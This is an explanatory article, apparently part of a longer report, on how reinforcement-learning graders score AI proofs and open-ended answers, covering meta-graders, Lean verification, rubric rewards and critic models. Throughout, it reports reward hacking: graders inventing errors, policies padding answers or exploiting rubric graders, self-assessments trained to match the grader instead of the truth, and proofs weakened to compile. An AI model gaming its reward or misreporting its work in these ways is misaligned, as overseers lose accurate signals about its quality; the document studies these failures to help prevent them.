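Format is 1 if the output contains an evaluation and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise. If the expert scored a proof 0.5, the grader earns 1 for predicting 0.5, and 0.5 for predicting 0 or 1.

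This reward doesn't depend on the issues the grader lists, so a grader that predicts the right score can earn it in full while inventing the errors. Invented errors are especially harmful here because DeepSeek's system later revises proofs in response to the listed issues.

The researchers therefore had experts score the grader's analyses, again with 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the reported issues existed and justified the score. They trained a meta-grader to predict these ratings and multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-grader's rating, so a correct score supported only by invented errors now received close to no reward. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. But the quality figures came from the same meta-grader used to train the grader, so part of the rise could come from analyses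 that get higher ratings from the meta-grader without being better.

### Rewarding accurate self-assessment

When the researchers asked a proof writer to produce a proof and evaluate it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. In the final system, the writer must follow every proof with a self-assessment in the grader's format, and the reward covers both:

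reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of self-score × quality of self-analysis)

The grader gives the proof score, and meta-grading gives the quality of the self-analysis. Accuracy is 1 minus the gap between the writer's score for its own proof and the grader's score. A response in the wrong format gets 0. In the first two cases below, the self-analysis is sound, so its quality is 1.

| Case | Grader's score | Self-score | For the proof | For the self-assessment | Reward |
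|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proof, rated correct | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Flawed proof, admitted as flawed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Flawed proof, called correct | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bonus for admitting a flaw, though small, can dominate training on problems that are too hard for the writer. Suppose all four attempts at a problem fail and the writer admits this in only one. The rewards are 0.24, 0, 0 and 0, which GRPO converts to advantages of +1.73 for that attempt and −0.58 for each of the others. If the reward depended on the proof alone, all four would get 0 and the writer would learn nothing from them. Solving the problem is still rewarded more than admitting failure, because even a correct proof that the writer wrongly rates as worthless gets 0.76.

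The formula treats the grader's score as the truth, even when the grader misses a flaw in a proof. In that case, the writer receives 1.00 if it calls the proof correct, but only 0.76 if it points out the flaw and scores the proof 0, because its self-score then disagrees with the grader's. The formula therefore trains the writer to predict the grader's score, which is the same as training it to be honest only when the grader is right.

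### Labelling new proofs without people

As the proof writer improves, its errors become subtler and the grader needs new training examples to keep up. Human annotation gets slower for the same reason. Shao and colleagues replaced it with the following procedure:

1. The grader writes *n* independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports an issue, the system runs *m* meta-checks on whether the issue is real. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
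3. The system looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least *k* of them are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no analysis reports an issue that survives the checks, the proof gets the label 1.
5. In any other case, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

For example, with *n* = 8, *m* = 5 and *k* = 2, two analyses might score a proof 0, one might score it 0.5 and five might score it 1. Each of the three analyses that scored it below 1 goes through five meta-checks. If at least three of the five checks confirm each analysis that gave 0, the label is 0. If the checks confirm only one of those two, the proof drops out of the automatic process. If they reject all three analyses, the label is 1.

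The procedure relies on the fact that confirming a reported error is easier than finding one. It also relies on repetition. If a single analysis has a one-in-five chance of spotting a certain flaw, there is an 83% chance that at least one of eight independent analyses will spot it. But repetition can't help with errors that the grader never recognises. A proof with such an error gets the label 1, and the next round of training teaches the grader to accept similar proofs.

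In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human annotation entirely. The researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they don't give a figure.

### Competition results in 2025, and mathematics since

For the hardest problems, the finished model writes 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each one. It uses the analyses, preferably ones that found fault, to revise the best proofs, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passes all 64 analyses. Mathematicians marked the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four problems and part of a fifth from China's 2024 olympiad, both gold-medal results. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in North America, where the best human score was 90. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and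 colleagues, 2026) estimates that this search could cost $3,000 per problem.

AI mathematics has since moved far beyond competitions. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community certified it a day later. Because Lean checked the proof, this success is little evidence of how well language models grade proofs in ordinary prose.

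### How well models mark proofs

Evidence on prose graders is less encouraging. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, designing each error to lose particular marks. Two experts marked the resulting 48 flawed or partly flawed solutions from 0 to 7, and the researchers compared these marks with those of 20 models.

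They measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It penalises disagreements by the square of the difference, so being four marks out counts 16 times as much as being one mark out. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. Every model scored below 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Given only the problem and the solution being marked, the best model scored 0.53.

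One remedy was to have a model argue for each of the eight possible marks, then judge repeatedly which argument was fairest, checking the plausible marks more often. This raised Gemini 3 Pro from 0.45 to 0.63, but it needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it can't help with an open problem. The study also used only six underlying problems, and models such as Gemini 3 Pro are no longer the strongest available. People planted the errors, and a model's natural mistakes may be easier or harder to spot.

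For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 proofs written by models, so any mistakes were natural ones. The problems came from university courses, doctoral exams and similar sources. Experts judged each proof and marked where any errors occurred, separating fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix. The last column below counts a rejection only if the grading model's explanation also agreed with the expert's.

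| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

The models' main weakness is accepting bad proofs, which in training would reinforce faulty arguments. Their error rates are probably higher than they would be on everyday proofs, because the researchers removed proofs that were trivial to judge and kept plausible ones that a grader judged inconsistently across repeated attempts.

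### Rejecting a proof if any check finds a flaw

DeepSeek's search accepts a proof only if it passes every check. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this rule on its own in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. Suppose a grader's readings are independent, and each has a 30% chance of spotting a subtle flaw and a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound proof.

| Rule | Flawed proof rejected | Sound proof rejected |
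|---|---|---|
| One check | 30% | 2% |
| Majority of nine checks | 10% | Almost 0% |
| Any one of nine checks | 96% | 17% |

Majority voting makes the grader less likely to catch the flaw in this example, because most readings miss it and outvote the few that don't. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, majority voting made almost no difference, while the pessimistic rule kept improving as they added checks.

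A grader can use repeated checks more efficiently by first reading the whole proof, then concentrating on each half, then on each quarter, and stopping as soon as it finds an error. With up to seven checks, GPT-5-mini's rejection rate for flawed olympiad solutions rose from about 66% to 82%, while its acceptance rate for correct ones fell from 92% to 85%.

Even that loss may be overstated. The researchers reviewed 20 cases in which GPT-5 had rejected a proof that the human markers had passed. In nine of them, GPT-5 had found a critical error that the markers had missed, and in another nine it had found a minor one. The other two rejections were baseless, compared with 18 of 20 for the much weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B. Human marks are therefore an imperfect standard for judging strong graders, while the extra checks mostly lead weak graders to report more nonexistent errors. The meta-checks in DeepSeek's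 labelling procedure guard against these false reports.

Kong and colleagues combined several of these methods. They trained a grader on about 2,000 expert annotations, with rewards from a meta-grader, and accepted a proof only if it passed all eight checks. Most of the annotated proofs were flawed, which could have taught the grader to reject nearly everything, so they added about 1,200 proofs that models had repaired using the experts' corrections. On a held-out set, the grader scored 82.1 on a measure that combines acceptance of valid proofs and rejection of invalid ones, well ahead of GPT-5.5.

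### Choosing a grader for a training run

A training run also needs a fast grader, so a large model can't check every proof dozens of times. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team chose a grader for a proof-writing model with only 4 billion parameters. The grader scores each proof from 0 to 7, using a marking scheme that Gemini 3 Pro wrote for that problem.

They compared graders by the errors that would affect training. For every solution, they took its score minus the average score for that problem, and measured how far this was from the same figure under a trusted grader. Suppose the trusted scores for four solutions are 6, 3, 2 and 1:

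| Grader | Scores | Average error in scores | Average error relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly generous | 7, 4, 3, 2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Fooled by the last solution | 6, 3, 2, 5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The usual measure treats these graders as equally good, although only the second would distort training, by rewarding the worst of the four solutions.

The wording of the instructions affected grading accuracy considerably. On 438 human-marked solutions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had an error of 1.21 points with a prompt that required strict adherence to the marking scheme, and between 1.36 and 1.57 with four other prompts. The choice of model had much less effect. On problems from the training set, with Gemini 3 Pro's marks as the gold standard, gpt-oss-20b had an error of 1.19 and gpt-oss-120b, which is six times larger, had an error of 1.16. Adding a reference proof made both models slightly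 less accurate. The researchers chose the small model with the strict prompt and no reference proof.

Reinforcement learning with a grader that was off by more than a point out of seven on average still improved a proof-writing model somewhat. The model's score rose from 33.3% to 44.9% on one proof benchmark, but only from 39.5% to 40.0% on another. An experienced evaluator who read a sample of the proofs found no clear sign of reward hacking and mostly agreed with Gemini 3 Pro, which had marked the benchmarks. They disagreed most about a long calculation for an IMO problem, which the evaluator judged to be wrong.

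### Proofs revised until the grader accepts them

A proof can become misleading even when no model is being trained. Many systems for solving hard problems alternate between a solver and a grader, with the solver revising its proof each time the grader finds a fault. Dang and colleagues found that this process can settle on a wrong proof that the grader rates as sound, which they call a "cognitive well". Each revision removes a fault that the grader found. If the grader misses the fatal flaw, the revisions improve the rest of the proof but leave that flaw in place, so the final proof is more convincing than the first draft but still wrong.

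For 28 of 30 hard olympiad problems, a 2025 system's own grader gave a solution full marks five times in a row. Most of these solutions were completely wrong. Five matching results would be strong evidence if the checks were independent, but they all used the same model and instructions. Dang and colleagues traced the high marks to a loophole in those instructions. In one run they examined, the accepted solution included an explicit statement that it was incomplete and gave two partial results instead.

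The system takes the doubtful step out of the proof and restates it as a separate conjecture. Fresh copies of the model then try to prove the conjecture and its opposite, without seeing the original argument. If the opposite turns out to be true, the solver is told that its approach can't work. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full system scored 55% on the 30 hard problems, compared with 34% for a version without this procedure that used at least as much computing per problem.

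Strictness mattered more than agreement with human marks. The researchers tested a strict grader with and without three sample solutions to compare against. A false acceptance is a mark of 6 or 7 for a proof that people gave 5 or less, and a false rejection is the reverse.

| Grader | False acceptances | False rejections | Agreement with human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe grader | 17.2% | 26.1% | 28.1% |
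| Severe grader with sample solutions | 26.9% | 8.8% | 49.8% |

The system solved problems better with the first grader, even though that grader matched human marks much less often. After a false rejection, the system does another round of work, but a false acceptance ends the search with a wrong proof.

Improving the grader along with the solver doesn't fully remove the problem. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent rewrote the code of a proof writer and a proof grader together. A new grader could replace the old one only if it did better on proofs that people had marked. A panel of three graders, including the system's own, gave the resulting proof writer an average of 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a hand-built one. Without the system's own grader, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08, so the apparent advantage disappeared. Both gaps are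 smaller than the uncertainty in the panel's averages, which is about 0.4 points.

### What formal checking settles

Formal checking does not depend on how persuasive a proof is. In Lean, a proof is code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and definitions by fixed rules. A gap of a single step makes the check fail, however elegant the argument is. Checking requires no understanding of the subject, so the kernel can check a proof that no person has read.

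Lean's kernel does not check whether the theorem in the code is the one people wanted. If someone translating a problem into Lean accidentally assumes that a number is both greater than 5 and less than 3, any conclusion follows from the contradiction, and the kernel will correctly accept a proof of it. During training, a policy that wrote its own formal statements could earn rewards by proving something easier than the original problem. Developers therefore have to set the statement in advance and make sure it matches the original problem.

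Code can compile without solving the announced problem if someone has weakened or changed the statement, as menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* explains. In the checks on the Riemann hypothesis, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code matched the definition in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Mathlib's contributors had written that definition before the proof existed, as part of a project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), checkers also confirmed that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, which ruled out an extra assumption hidden in the 17 million lines of code.

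The kernel is software and could contain a bug, so the community also ran several independently written checkers. Mint reports that two of these come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof, which protected them from any malicious code in the original files. Mathematicians still have to work out what the new ideas are. Alpöge released the proof before mastering much of the mathematics around it, and hopes to simplify and explain the proof.

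The other limitation is the amount of work and computation required. Most proofs are written in prose, and translating one into Lean means filling in every step that a human reader would take for granted. Huang and colleagues cite a system that needs hundreds of model calls and millions of tokens for an average Putnam problem. Outside mathematics and software, there is often no precise statement to translate.

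One compromise is to use Lean to produce training data for a prose grader. *LeanPRM* (2026) labels a prose proof as correct only if a Lean version compiles and a reviewing model confirms that the two versions match step by step. A grader trained on these labels can mark prose proofs without translating them into Lean. Lean guarantees that the formal version is valid, but the label on the prose proof can still be wrong if the reviewing model misjudges the match.

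## Can a list of criteria replace an overall judgement of quality?

A proof is either valid or invalid, but medical advice can be accurate, incomplete and badly explained all at once. A grader that has to put one number on such an answer must decide which qualities matter and how much. A rubric makes those decisions in advance. It is a list of criteria, usually specific to one prompt, each with a weight. A language model decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

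reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

Developers can handle faults in the same way by wording the criterion positively, for example "the response avoids misinformation", so that an answer without the fault earns the criterion's weight.

### A worked example

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 mEq because correcting the acidity too quickly is also risky. The table uses four of the rubric's seven criteria.

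Suppose one answer gives the calculation, the dose and the reason for caution in four sentences. Another takes 16 sentences and also interprets the test results, lists causes of acidosis that nobody asked about, and wrongly says that there is no need to monitor the patient's potassium.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 5 | Met | Met |
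| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | Met | Met |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | Met | Met |
| Says that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Reward | | 14 ÷ 16 = 0.88 | 16 ÷ 16 = 1.00 |

Bicarbonate can push potassium dangerously low, so the mistake could hurt the patient, but no criterion covers it. The padded answer gets the higher reward. In a GRPO group of only these two answers, the padded one would have an advantage of +1 and the short one −1.

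### Who writes the criteria

Having experts write the criteria is the most expensive option. Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for OpenAI's HealthBench, a test built from 5,000 medical conversations, and a language model checks answers against them. Few developers could afford this for every training prompt, so Gunjal and colleagues had models write the rubrics. GPT-4o wrote them for about 20,000 medical prompts and o3-mini for about 20,000 science prompts. Both models worked from reference answers and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

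The researchers compared sources of criteria by training a 7-billion-parameter policy on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and testing it on 1,000 others. In every run below, the grader gave each answer a single score from 1 to 10.

| What the grader had besides the question and answer | Policy's HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
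| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| The physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

A rubric that a model wrote without help was about as useful as a reference answer, and a rubric based on a reference answer was more useful than either. The reference-based rubric also did about as well as the one physicians wrote, so the expert's knowledge seems to matter more than having the expert write the criteria. In other runs, using the same four general criteria for every prompt worked worse than using a separate rubric for each prompt. Removing the criteria about pitfalls made no difference, and the researchers suspect this is because models are bad at predicting which mistakes the model being trained will make.

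GPT-4o-mini graded the policy's answers both in training and in the final test, so a policy that had learned to exploit its mistakes would have looked better than it was. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because they can be marked against known answers. In the main experiments, rubrics raised HealthBench scores by up to 31% in relative terms over plain 1-to-10 scoring, but raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, by only about 7%. The tests measure different things, but the GPQA-Diamond result is better evidence that the policy improved.

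### Kimi K2 grades itself

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used rubrics to train Kimi K2, a large open-weight model from July 2025. For tasks such as creative writing, K2 generated several answers and acted as its own critic, comparing them in pairs. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes three kinds of rubric: core rubrics for the assistant's general values, prescriptive rubrics to prevent reward hacking, and rubrics that Moonshot's staff wrote for particular situations. According to a tutorial by the cloud company DigitalOcean, the core values include clarity and conversational fluency, and the prescriptive rules forbid opening with praise. The critic could weigh most rubrics against its own judgement, but Moonshot made some mandatory.

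A model that grades itself could become more lenient as training goes on. To prevent this, Moonshot kept training the critic on K2's latest attempts at problems with checkable answers. Moonshot hopes that a critic that learns to spot K2's current mistakes in maths will also judge its essays better. It credits the method with broad improvements, but gives no figures that separate its effect from that of the rest of the training. Moonshot also set a length limit for each type of task and penalised answers that exceeded it, which is a crude but direct way to discourage padding.

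### Mistaken verdicts

A policy can exploit a rubric by finding wording that the grader wrongly accepts as meeting a criterion. It can also meet the criteria properly while its answers get worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured these two problems separately.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science prompts, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the grader. Their gold standard was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92% of each. Every 25 updates, the researchers calculated the share, by weight, of the criteria the grader had just started to credit that all three panel members rejected.

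With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Late in the medical run, about two-thirds of the policy's new gains were therefore undeserved. With gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at update 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by update 450, while the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the end.

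The researchers sorted 53,447 of these mistakes into three groups:

- In 36%, the answer met only part of a criterion, for instance by naming a drug when the criterion asked for the drug and its dose.
- In 35%, the grader gave credit for something that the answer had only implied or had left out.
- In 29%, the grader accepted a related claim, or a mention of the general topic, in place of the specific claim.

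GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but the proportion in each group was nearly the same. Rubric writers could probably prevent many mistakes in the first group by putting only one requirement in each criterion.

A panel of three strong models is expensive to run throughout training, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its context, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers when given only the prompt. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being shown them. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 updates of the panel's highest score. The training grader's score kept rising almost to the end, so it didn't indicate when to stop.

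### Criteria that leave out what matters

A more accurate grader does not fix an incomplete rubric. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts when it judged without the rubric. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

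The likely cause is that about 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only about 9% depended on claims being true or on leaving something out. Even in HealthBench, whose criteria were written by physicians, the split was 76% to 23%. Rubric writers can fairly easily list the facts that belong in a good answer, but they can't list every false or irrelevant statement that a policy might add.

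This explanation rests on correlations, and the researchers ran each configuration only once. The judges without a rubric were models, not doctors. But language models are usually biased towards long answers, so this bias doesn't explain why these judges preferred the shorter ones.

### Rewarding precision as well as coverage

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, describe the problem in terms borrowed from search engines. The usual rubric reward measures recall, the share of the wanted content that the answer includes. It ignores precision, the share of the answer's content that is worth including. Their reward, called FORK, uses both. It measures precision as follows:

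1. A language model splits the answer into units of about one sentence, leaving out greetings and headings.
2. For each criterion, the grader identifies the units that help to meet it. Those units share one point of credit equally, so if four sentences all give the dose, each gets a quarter of a point.
3. The grader sets a threshold, and a unit counts as necessary if its total credit from all the criteria reaches it.
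4. The grader separately checks whether each unit is factually correct.
5. Precision is the share of units that are both necessary and correct.

The basic version then combines the two measures with a harmonic mean:

reward = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the bicarbonate example, suppose that all four sentences of the short answer count, but only four of the padded answer's 16 do. The short answer has a recall of 0.88 and a precision of 1, for a reward of 0.93. The padded answer has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.25, for a reward of 0.40. An ordinary average of recall and precision would give the padded answer 0.63, because high recall would make up for most of the padding.

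Ryu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with different rewards. They then used GPT-5.4 to measure coverage and precision on medical prompts and to compare, without a rubric, each trained model's answers with the original model's.

| Training reward | Criteria covered | Precision | Preferred to original | Preferred to original on HealthBench | Length, original = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
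| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | – | 1.0 |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 7.1% | 3.8 |
| Coverage, with two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 18.5% | 3.5 |
| Coverage, with new criteria added during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 22.1% | 3.6 |
| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 71.6% | 1.5 |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 74.1% | 1.5 |

Training on coverage alone produced answers nearly four times as long, which GPT-5.4 almost never preferred. Adding two criteria, that every part of the answer should be necessary and every claim correct, hardly helped on the medical prompts. One reason may be that each criterion is judged yes or no for the whole answer, so an answer with one unnecessary sentence fails just as one with 40 does. FORK measures how much of the answer is padding, so cutting each unnecessary sentence improves the policy's score.

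For the overall-preference reward, the grader considered coverage, necessity and correctness, then decided whether it preferred the new answer to the original model's. The policy trained this way did almost as well as FORK in GPT-5.4's comparisons, though this reward has an advantage there because it closely resembles the test. FORK's clearer benefit is covering more of the criteria. A version of FORK that gives recall slightly more weight covered 35.8%, the same as coverage-only training, with a precision of 49.0%.

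FORK's weak point is judging what is necessary. The training grader's direct judgements on this correlated at only 0.53 with those of three stronger models, so the researchers replaced direct judgement with the credit system. When they deleted sentences from a sample of answers, starting with those the credit system rated least necessary, coverage barely fell until about 40% of the sentences were gone.

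Developers can also make a rubric harder to exploit without changing its criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignored a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each update. They used the same selection for every answer to a prompt so that the scores stayed comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the score only some of the time. In their science runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, the score from a stronger judge fell 21.5 points from its peak when training used the full rubric, and 16.4 points when it dropped half the criteria.

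Dropout slowed the decline but hardly changed the peak, so stopping at the peak would have given a better policy than either full run. Detecting the peak is difficult because the stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the training grader. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training, and developers could combine this with dropout.

### Does splitting the judgement help?

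*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, tested whether checking criteria one at a time is more accurate than forming a single impression, using answers that experts had already scored. One method gave the grader the whole rubric and asked for one score. Another, called decomposition, used o4-mini to turn a general rubric into a hierarchy of smaller criteria. The grader judged these, and a formula combined the results. A third method, used where experts had already written a list of required items, checked each item in a separate call.

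The table shows average error as a fraction of the scoring scale, so lower is better.

| Task and grader | Whole rubric | Split judgement |
|---|---|---|
| School essays, GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.155 (decomposition) |
| School essays, GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.136 (decomposition) |
| Replies to harmful requests, GPT-4.1 | 0.098 | 0.235 (decomposition) |
| Biology answers, GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 (separate items) |
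| Biology answers, GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 (separate items) |
| Biology answers, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 (separate items) |

All five graders did worse with decomposition than with an overall judgement on both tasks where the researchers tried it. On the harmful-request task, scored from 0 to 3, GPT-4.1's average error rose from about 0.3 points to 0.7. But the test only covered criteria that a model derived from a general rubric, with weights fitted to synthetic answers. Dev and colleagues suspect that those weights didn't suit real answers. The harmful-request task also depends on a single question, whether the model went along with the request, so there was little to gain by splitting it.

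Checking separate items is closer to how rubric rewards work, and the results were mixed. On the biology answers, it helped the three smaller models and hurt the two larger ones, although with only 48 questions, most of these differences are within the margin of error. On a task that involved ordering DNA, it was worse for all five. None of the graders were reasoning models, which can work through a list within a single response, so the results may not carry over to current graders.

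Dev and colleagues compared ways of using criteria but did not test a grader without any. Gunjal and colleagues did, and found that a rubric helped graders of every size recognise the better of two medical answers, and helped small graders most. In training, a rubric raised the policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7% with a 7-billion-parameter grader, but only from 24.9% to 25.0% with a 14-billion-parameter one.

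They also found that training produced a better policy overall when the grader read the whole rubric and gave one score than when it gave separate verdicts that were added up. That agrees with the RAND results for larger models. A list of criteria therefore seems to work better as guidance for an overall judgement than as a replacement for it, except perhaps when the grader is too weak to handle the whole list at once. But separate verdicts let a developer see which criteria earned the reward, and their weighted totals produce fewer ties than whole-number scores.

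### Giving the grader the solution

A rubric is one way to give the grader information that the policy doesn't have. *Graders should cheat* (Zhou, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) calls this privileged information and tests several kinds, including worked solutions, guidelines for particular prompts and descriptions of images.

The clearest results come from olympiad-level maths. Human experts judged 136 pairs of solutions, and the researchers measured how closely each grader's preferences correlated with the experts', where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. Seeing the correct solution raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correlation from 0.34 to 0.71. A program that checked only the final answers reached 0.60, so the model was also getting useful information from the reasoning. Small graders that saw the solution, such as Gemma 2 27B, outperformed every larger grader that didn't.

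On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons, guidelines raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro from 88.1% to 94.4%, and that of the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash from 82.1% to 88.0%. These gains are harder to interpret because the guidelines may have been partly tailored to this benchmark. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote them for some categories from 20 comparisons with known verdicts, and the researchers wrote them by hand for the hardest ones. On questions about images, a reference answer helped more than guidelines or image descriptions, and human graders also improved with the extra information.

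Privileged information reduced some of the graders' biases but not all. On the image questions, a preference for longer answers could account for 73% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's mistakes without the extra information and 64% with it. The share that a preference for heavy formatting could account for fell from 20% to 9%. The share that matched a preference for the model's own answers hardly changed, from 43% to 45%, so the researchers suggest using a different model as the grader.

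A reference solution is less useful when good answers can differ from it, which may be why a reference proof didn't help the QED-Nano graders. It also has to exist before grading starts, so it can't help with open problems.

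## Can models that criticise or argue with each other supply the grade?

When there is no reference solution, a grader can get help from another model, called a critic, which reads the question and answer and writes down what seems wrong. The grader, who may be a person or a model, then uses the critique to grade the answer. This method depends on flaws being easier to confirm than to find.

### Critic models

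Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested whether a model's critiques help people find flaws in summaries of stories and articles. They trained language models on critiques written by people, then asked labellers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Labellers listed about 50% more flaws when they could see eight of the model's critiques than when they worked unaided.

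The labellers might have been accepting bad suggestions, so the researchers also had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot. Labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the aided labellers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unaided labellers', so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest. Help also lowered the average rating of model-written summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

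Less encouragingly, the models could often classify an answer as flawed but not describe the flaw. The researchers found no clear sign that this gap was smaller in larger models. The gap limits a critic's usefulness, because the grader only sees what the critic writes.

Two years later OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded what each bug was. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used these rankings to train the critic with RLHF. Planting the bugs gave the contractors a known error to check each critique against, and critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

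On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It also caught more planted bugs than contractors did, although they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. The researchers then ran it on ChatGPT training data that a labeller had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, reviewers who saw its critique gave the answer a much lower rating 24% of the time. Without critiques, a second labeller disagreed that strongly only 6% of the time. This comparison probably overstates CriticGPT's benefit, because the 24% seems to cover only answers it had already flagged.

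CriticGPT also invented bugs. A long list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, but it is also more likely to include imaginary ones. The researchers controlled this by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of:

reward-model score + bonus × number of passages criticised

Suppose a critique with two comments scores 3.0 and one with five comments scores 2.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the short critique wins by 3.2 to 2.9, but with a bonus of 0.3, the long one wins by 3.9 to 3.6. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would produce the best training data, because they never trained a policy on the resulting grades. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, but the editing requires a person for every answer.

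Researchers have since tried to reward critics for being useful instead of for pleasing a rater. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), a model uses a critique to revise its answer several times, and the critic's reward is the share of revisions that a judge prefers to the original. If the judge prefers four of five revisions, the reward is 0.8. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains the critic to tell right answers from wrong ones before training it to give helpful feedback. *RefCritic* (2025) rewards both skills together, and reports that reinforcement learning produced deeper critiques of maths solutions than fine-tuning on examples did. Critics should get little reward for inventing flaws under these schemes, since correcting an invented flaw doesn't improve the answer. DeepSeek's meta-grader for proofs penalises invented flaws directly.

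### Debate

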